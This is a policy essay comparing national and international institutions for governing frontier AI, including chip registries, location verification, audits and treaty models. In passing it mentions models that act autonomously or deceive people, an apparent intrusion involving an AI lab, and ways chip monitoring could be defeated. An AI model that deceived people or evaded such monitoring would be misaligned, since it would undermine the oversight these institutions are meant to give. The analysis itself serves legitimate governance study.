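Sectoral regulators can't oversee every decision about a general-purpose model, because some are made before the model enters any sector. The best time to find out whether a model can help to make a toxin is before its developer releases it. If the developer plans to publish the weights, that is also the last chance to do anything about it. At that stage the model is not yet a medical device, a bank's fraud detector or part of a weapon, so a medicines regulator would have no reason to ask for access, and a chemical weapons inspector wouldn't be entitled to it.

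Two other duties don't clearly belong to any existing agency. One is monitoring what models do inside the company that built them, as at OpenAI before the intrusion into Hugging Face. The other is tracking AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other hazard arrive sooner. The 2024 researchers similarly found that risks from models that act autonomously or deceive people were harder to assign to an existing agency than biological or cyber risks.

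The objection about duplication is weaker for testing before release. If the health, cyber, nuclear and chemical agencies each wanted to test a model, the developer would have to arrange access four times. A single testing centre could arrange access once and let specialists from each agency design their own tests. This would also ease the shortage of experts, since the specialists could stay in their own agencies.

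A sectoral agency can also handle hazards for all sectors. This has partly happened in the United States, where two cyber and security agencies, the NSA and CISA, now help run the review of frontier models. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* describes the order as a national-security and cybersecurity measure rather than comprehensive AI regulation. An agency that takes on this broader role will probably focus most on the hazards it knows best.

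The objection about power remains, but it applies mainly to a body that decides who may release or use a model. An office that only tests models and passes on reports is much less threatening. RAND's proposal to pool warning signs in biology also needs someone to collect information, not to issue licences. However, an office with only these functions can't stop a dangerous release. A legislature could give that power to a different agency, with published criteria and a right of appeal to the courts, so that the people who find a danger don't also decide what happens to the company.

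On balance, there is a good case for a small central office that receives reports and tests models, but a weak one for moving whole areas of regulation into it. The 2024 plan comes close to this, because it centralises reporting and leaves the response to specialists. A country that doesn't want a new office could get part of the benefit by requiring each agency to copy its AI warnings to the others, though somebody would still have to read them together.

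### The hypothetical case under both arrangements

Suppose first that country A relies on sectoral agencies. Before publishing the weights, the developer tests its model. It tells the chemical authority that the model can plan the synthesis of a poison, and the cyber agency that the model can break into hospital networks. The chemical authority replies that the ingredients are hard to buy, and the cyber agency replies that other models can already do the same. Both may be right, and neither asks for a delay. The developer publishes the weights, and the group in country C downloads them.

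The attack could still fail if a chemical supplier in C reports a suspicious order or the hospital has installed its updates. If the supplier stops the order, the people in C are safe from the chemical half of the plan even if nobody in A compared the two reports. This is the best result the sectoral arrangement can produce, and it depends on the quality of agencies in C, not A.

Now suppose that A has a coordinator. The developer sends one report, and the coordinator brings the chemical and cyber groups together. The groups are then more likely to notice that someone could poison people while the hospital's computers are down. They might ask the developer to wait a month while hospitals in A repair their networks, prepare to work on paper and check their supplies of antidotes. If the developer refused, the coordinator could do no more unless A's law gave some agency the power to order a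 delay.

These preparations would protect hospitals in A, but the group plans to attack in C. The coordinator helps C only if it sends a warning there, and in 2026 it would have no established route for one. With an expert group like the one Woods proposes, an official in A could call a colleague in C or, if C isn't in the G20, in a member country in its region. The official would only need to say, before the company publishes the weights, that hospitals should prepare for both kinds of attack at once, without revealing how to make the poison or break into the network.

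## Proposals for international institutions

A permanent international institution could give officials the contact they need to warn another country about a dangerous model. It could also do things that an informal group of experts can't, such as inspecting data centres.

The idea gained support in September 2026, when Norway and Finland launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It envisages an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister compared the institution to the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The appeal doesn't set the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among its first signatories, according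 to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

Some in the industry also want an international institution. In June, OpenAI proposed one that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo. In July, staff of several rival laboratories asked the US government to support international tools for pacing AI, Fortune (2026) reported. A company has a commercial reason to prefer worldwide rules, because a limit on every laboratory doesn't make it fall behind its competitors, and endorsing an institution that doesn't exist yet requires very little of it.

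### Five jobs for an institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that governments might need to perform together. Several of the eleven researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The five jobs below group related functions from that list, and most later proposals combine some of these jobs.

| Job | Precedent | Main difficulty with AI |
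|---|---|---|
| **Build scientific consensus** | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little settled research, and political pressure on the experts |
| **Set standards and help states apply them** | International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards take years and new models take months |
| **Verify compliance** | IAEA | States fear both cheating and the loss of secrets |
| **Restrict inputs** | Export controls on AI chips | The same inputs have many harmless uses |
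| **Share benefits** | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Sharing a capable model can spread its dangers |

Ho and colleagues also considered a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. They worried that it would draw researchers away from the companies that have the most advanced models, and that those companies would not give it enough access.

Agreed standards can close a scope gap by covering a hazard that national laws leave out, and shared benefits can narrow a membership gap by giving countries a reason to join. But none of the five jobs closes a responsibility gap unless the institution's rules also determine who acts when somebody finds a dangerous model.

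### Building consensus

The UN's scientific panel already does much of what Ho and colleagues proposed for a "Commission on Frontier AI", at least for non-military AI. But it has less research to draw on than its climate counterpart, the IPCC. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite drew on 14,000 papers, whereas there was still little research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. Findings about one generation of models also may not hold for the next.

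Consensus on the harm from an AI race could still matter a good deal. In RAND's model, each country's caution depends on how harmful both think racing would be. In practice, Washington and Beijing may disagree about that, so an assessment they both trusted might change what each is willing to do.

Accascina (2026) objects in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that the UN deals with AI only as something countries receive. It has no technical staff where companies build and test the models. British and American institutes test the models under voluntary agreements, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members shouldn't have the same assurance. One likely reason is that a company will show an unreleased model to two governments more readily than to 193. The other members could receive the test results without access to the model, but they would then have to trust the British and American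 testers.

### Certifying countries' own oversight

An institution can set standards without sending anyone into a laboratory. The most recent design of this kind is Robert Trager's *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek translation of an essay he wrote for Foreign Affairs in December. Trager, an Oxford researcher who also worked on Ho and colleagues' paper, sees little hope of a binding US-China treaty at present. His alternative would work like this:

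1. Governments create the body through a summit declaration, which could take months where a treaty would take years.
2. Members agree on standards. These might forbid the deployment of models that pose severe biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision.
3. Each country writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its own companies.
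4. The body certifies countries that comply and publicly lists those that don't.
5. Members trade AI products, chips and cloud services only with certified countries.

The proposed model for an international AI institution is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. It began in 1989 as a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. It puts countries with poor controls on grey and black lists but doesn't inspect banks itself. Banks then avoid those countries because a mistake with a risky customer could cost them billions in fines. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Trager adds that it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which counters the complaint that international standards are always slow.

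The members of an international certification body could make its scope as wide as they chose. The body would make each government responsible for the developers on its territory. Each government would still have to decide which of its agencies should act, and the body could refuse to certify a country that hadn't named one.

Getting the United States and China to join would be harder. Trager expects that they would, particularly if their trading partners do. Those partners have some leverage because the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, Germany makes optical parts and South Korea makes memory. But the United States designs the leading chips and trains many of the leading models, so a member that cut it off would also suffer badly. The Financial Action Task Force, by contrast, had American support from the start. A blacklist would probably work well against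 a small country that wanted to attract unregulated developers, but much less well against the United States or China.

A trade penalty also does not directly prevent free downloads, and in the hypothetical case the group in country C bought nothing. The standards could help earlier by requiring country A to test a model for both chemical and cyber dangers before allowing its release, and by requiring country B to remove a dangerous copy when another member asked. B's government would risk losing access to chips if it refused, and no existing agreement gives it a comparable reason to act.

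### Lessons from five security agreements

Other proposed institutions would verify what developers and armed forces do. Wasil and colleagues (2024) present case studies of five agreements on dual-use technology, including the START treaties, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia.

| | Main powers | Who decides | Inspection | Known or alleged violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
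| **IAEA** | Checks nuclear sites, reports to the UN Security Council | Board of 35, with 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology | Yes | Iran's secret programme, exposed in 2002 |
| **START treaties** | Limit two countries' arsenals | Joint commission, by consensus | Each side inspects the other | Russia halted inspections in 2022 |
| **OPCW** | Checks chemical sites, can suspend a member's rights | Council of 41, usually by two-thirds | Routine, or at a member's request | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
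| **Wassenaar Arrangement** | Agrees control lists, exchanges information | All members, by consensus | None | Critics accuse Russia of obstructing updates to the lists |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Relies on national laws and shared information | Conferences of its members | None | A Soviet programme with more than 50,000 staff |

The OPCW's voting rule would transfer easily to AI because nothing in it depends on chemistry. When one member requests a challenge inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An accused state would need 31 of the 41 votes to keep inspectors out, whereas one permanent member can block action in the Security Council. Wasil and colleagues also suggest reserving seats or extra voting power for the leading AI countries, as the IAEA does for leading nuclear countries, and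 electing other members by region.

Politics undermined these agreements even when inspections worked. The IAEA reported that Iran was initially keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran then reduced its compliance. Russia suspended its participation in the last START treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. An AI agreement between the United States and China could collapse over Taiwan even if every inspection went well.

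Arms-control inspection methods work poorly for finished AI models. Under the first START treaty, inspectors stayed at certain sites day and night and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a controlled item. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Someone could easily move or delete it within twelve hours. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes find traces of uranium in dust long after the material has gone, but a deleted file may not leave a similar trace.

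Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that cyber weapons depend on secrecy. A state that let inspectors list its cyber tools would therefore lose much of their value, whereas counting a state's explosives doesn't make them less powerful.

In 2001, the United States rejected a protocol for verifying compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The US ambassador was worried about companies' secrets and also objected that a country could still cheat by hiding work at sites it did not have to declare. The same objection would be stronger for AI, because software needs no special building once it has been trained.

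Inspectors could monitor large training runs much as they would missile factories. These runs need huge numbers of chips, months of work and as much electricity as a town, so inspectors can look for the data centers by satellite and count the chips inside. They could learn a lot about who can train a frontier model, but very little about who has a copy of one.

### Verification technology in 2026

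Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a registry that would track each advanced chip from factory to scrapyard, starting with reports from only six companies. Inspectors would check a random sample. If 1% of the chips in a registry had gone missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Inspectors would therefore need to check relatively few chips, but random checks can't find chips that nobody registered.

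A server could also verify a chip's approximate location. It sends the chip a puzzle that can be solved only with the chip's secret key, and measures how long the answer takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, unless somebody has copied the key. A similar technique could show whether a chip is being used for an undeclared training run without revealing the content of the work.

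In 2024 Özcan noted that existing chips could not continuously confirm their location or be shut down remotely. Progress since then has been partial. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such methods feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies methods for tracking chips and enforcing limits, but it considers only whether they would work technically, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

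One technical problem is that a government may suspect a rival of tampering with any monitoring device the rival built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what enters and leaves a group of linked chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from this raw evidence of computer use whether anyone had broken an agreement.

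Counting chips also becomes less useful as better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, therefore looks at how states could verify limits on research itself. He lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and he warns that others may prove undesirable.

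Older methods such as auditing may be enough for a first agreement. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors could check limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an article from the online publication AI Frontiers, similarly argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major companies instead of waiting for new technology. Auditors could examine what a model can do, which can't be determined by counting chips. They could also see far more commercial and military secrets, so this approach avoids the technical problem but creates a political one.

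### An agency and a treaty for chips

Belfield combines several of these tools into four institutions. The first is national regulation of frontier training, based on the amount of computing it uses. The second is an International AI Agency, which would set common safeguards, monitor companies and data centres, and promote access to AI. It would grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes, starting with light checks, such as whether companies had published what they promised, and adding inspections of data centres last.

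His third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to cooperate with the agency. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant, much as parties to the NPT export nuclear material only under safeguards. The restriction would affect about one chip in 400,000. It would remain effective because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country couldn't avoid it by stockpiling.

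The fourth institution is a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would carry out the largest training runs in secure facilities. A single organisation would then be responsible for models that several competing firms now develop.

The agency could deal with several hazards at once, and its staff would have a clear duty to monitor. But Belfield thinks it would most likely consist of American allies without China, because of rivalry, espionage and Chinese anger at the existing chip controls. That would leave half of the membership gap open. He argues that China would at least have a route to advanced chips if it accepted the safeguards.

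Belfield's design also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing more computing power, and he acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker otherwise. Evidence from China casts doubt on this assumption. China's best models are only months behind the American ones, yet none it had released by October 2026 had reached the computing threshold Belfield treats as standard. An agency that examined only models above that threshold would have missed all of them.

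### Non-proliferation with norms of use

Emery-Xu and colleagues examine which arrangements have controlled powerful military technologies in the past. They find only one multilateral option with a strong historical precedent, in which states prevent the technology from spreading and agree on norms for how those that have it may use it. They call this NPT+, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the norms that developed around nuclear weapons.

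NPT+ would place fewer demands on the leading powers than most designs do. They could continue to develop AI as long as they kept it from others and observed limits on its use. The norms could cover military AI, which the civil agreements exclude. However, countries without advanced AI would have to accept limits that do not apply to the leading powers, and the norms would bind governments but not the group in country C.

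Open-weight models are an even bigger obstacle to NPT+. Both the United States and China would have to stop the open release of models above some level of capability, which neither does now. Until they do, NPT+ could slow the spread of chips and unpublished models, but not of open-weight models, which are the easiest to misuse.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider stricter options. Verified limits on development would address more risks, but they find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. An international monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced AI, would need less intrusive monitoring than limits on many national programmes, though states might have to give up some sovereignty. If governments choose nothing, one country or company may end up with a monopoly anyway. The researchers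 conclude that it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible.

### A control system for a model's whole life

In the 2024 brief for CFG, Özcan responds to her own criticism of partial frameworks by proposing a multilateral system that would cover every stage of a model's life. It would include registration, tests for safety and dangerous capabilities before development and before deployment, strong security against theft or leaks, and enforcement against all developers.

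In principle, this proposal closes the scope and membership gaps, because testing can cover any hazard and no developer is exempt. It also takes effect before a model exists, whereas export controls and weapons treaties mostly apply later. In the hypothetical case, someone would have had the power to stop the release.

Özcan doesn't specify who would carry out the tasks in her outline. She suggests that the UN, the G7 and the AI summits coordinate their work, since the first two have experience with security agreements and the summits have closer ties to industry. Without a division of labour, the three forums would recreate the problem she raised about the OPCW and AI regulators. Her design is therefore best read as a list of tasks to be assigned under other proposals. Trager's proposed body could give most of them to national regulators, while Belfield's proposed agency would do more of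 the checking itself.

### Sharing benefits and a UN-centred framework

Countries that will never train frontier models may see little reason to regulate them. Ho and colleagues suggest a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or build advanced AI for poorer countries and could make access conditional on joining a safety agreement. The IAEA similarly offers help with peaceful nuclear technology.

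A general-purpose model useful enough to serve as a reward for member countries may also be dangerous. Hosting the model centrally would reduce the risk, since members could use it without receiving the weights, but they would then depend on whoever controlled the servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises the same concern about verification built into chips, which could become a system that poorer countries "can use but cannot govern".

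Fairness is also central to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), in which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and many contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes. The document is dated November 2025 but appeared online a year later.

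The paper argues that AI risks cross borders and that no single country's rules can contain them. It criticises export controls as a zero-sum approach that makes cooperation harder. As evidence of urgency, it reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the increase probably reflects greater press interest.

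This UN-centred framework could have the widest membership of any design here, and it aims to clarify who is responsible for what. Its main weakness is that it would probably lack the United States, given President Trump's opposition to global control of AI. Belfield's agency, by contrast, would probably leave out China. The current UN bodies also exclude military AI, so a framework built on them would leave it out too unless states changed those bodies' terms.

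### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Many of these designs borrow from nuclear institutions. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons not to:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology has a few, and weapons are the most important of them politically.
- AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium. Advanced chips come close, but smugglers move them, rivals are learning to make them and better algorithms reduce the need for them.
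- Even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy considers an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because AI's spread is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

Belfield answers that although a finished model may be intangible, training one, like enriching uranium, requires rare equipment that governments can find. The supply chain for advanced chips is even more concentrated, with between one and three companies involved in many steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list. Other critics had said that countries agreed about nuclear dangers in 1957 but don't agree about AI. He replies that tests of new models will produce the missing evidence. In response to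 the criticism that the IAEA had failed, he notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members have joined it.

Supporters and critics of the nuclear analogy are mostly talking about different stages. The analogy works fairly well for the first training of a frontier model, but poorly for everything that happens after someone publishes it. A country that copies a bomb design still needs enriched uranium for each bomb, whereas someone who copies a published model needs only a computer to run it.

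The third objection also has a worrying implication. If the value of AI rises gradually, a state gains little from holding a year-old model. But an attacker needs only a model that is good enough, so old models can remain dangerous long after governments have lost interest in them.

AI Frontiers instead recommends bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, a proposal close to Trager's. So someone who entirely rejects the nuclear analogy can still support an international institution. Belfield says the difference between certifying countries and inspecting companies is a matter of degree.

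### Speed, inspection and small groups

The IAEA's history gives some support to the complaint that broad institutions are slow. Belfield writes that the agency's standard inspection agreement came roughly 13 years after its founding. He takes this as encouragement to start small, but an AI body that took 13 years to begin inspections would have missed the whole period in which today's frontier models appeared.

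An international institution's speed may depend less on its size than on its voting rules. The OPCW has 193 members and can order a challenge inspection within hours. The Wassenaar Arrangement is much smaller, but its consensus rule lets one member hold up changes to its export control lists, and the others can't expel that member. A large AI institution could still act quickly if a majority of its members, or its staff, could decide urgent matters.

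A small group of states can also act before all states agree. Ho and colleagues think that urgent risks might first need action by the leading AI states or by like-minded countries, but they warn that such clubs can find it harder to recruit others later. A club can grow when outsiders lose money by staying out, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) did. The START treaties had only two parties, which avoided long negotiations among many states, but either government could end inspections by itself.

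Rivals may refuse inspections. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that the IAEA mostly monitors regional powers and that great powers have not accepted equally intrusive monitoring. The START treaties are at least a partial exception, since Washington and Moscow admitted each other's inspectors to nuclear sites after years of relying on satellites and intelligence, which needed no permission. An AI agreement could start the same way, with satellite images of data centres and reports on their electricity use, and add inspections if relations improved. The images and reports would reveal unusually large projects but not what a model can do.

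### One central body or many overlapping ones

Much of the early enthusiasm was for a single institution. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect a regime complex instead. This is a set of overlapping institutions with different members and no authority above them all. The regime complex for climate change includes treaties, scientific panels, development banks, UN agencies and networks of cities.

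There are three arguments that a system of several separate institutions could suit AI. Different institutions can work on science, access and military use at the same time. Each can choose its own members, so a dispute over who may join one need not stop the others. And states can make progress through declarations and shared practices even when they cannot agree on treaties. On this view, the many existing arrangements are an early version of such a system, not a failed attempt at a central one.

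Without anyone to coordinate them, institutions that govern dual-use AI may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and governments can take a question to whichever forum suits them. Klein and Patrick treat cyberspace governance as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left it badly fragmented. AI governance may fragment in the same way. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) places within the AI regime complex. If that organization and a group of American allies certified countries by different standards, a developer could seek out the easier standard.

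A central body would be easier to hold responsible, because if every dangerous finding had to go to one office, that office couldn't assume that another was dealing with it. But a veto, a budget crisis or the departure of one major power could stop the central body's work on every hazard at once. Separate institutions reduce that risk. When Russia suspended New START, a nuclear arms treaty, the OPCW's chemical weapons inspectors could carry on because they work under a different treaty.

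Whether a single institution is needed also depends on the task. A limit on training runs would need a single count of chips, because a country could otherwise declare different totals to different inspectors. Existing institutions could continue to handle advice on nerve agents and repairs to software separately if they agreed on a procedure for warnings. If a testing institute in country A found that a model could help to plan both halves of the attack, it would notify the OPCW, the cyber agencies of other members and a contact in each government. The agreement would name one of them to lead. The lead institution would have to check within a day or two that somebody was handling each part, but it would not need power over the others.
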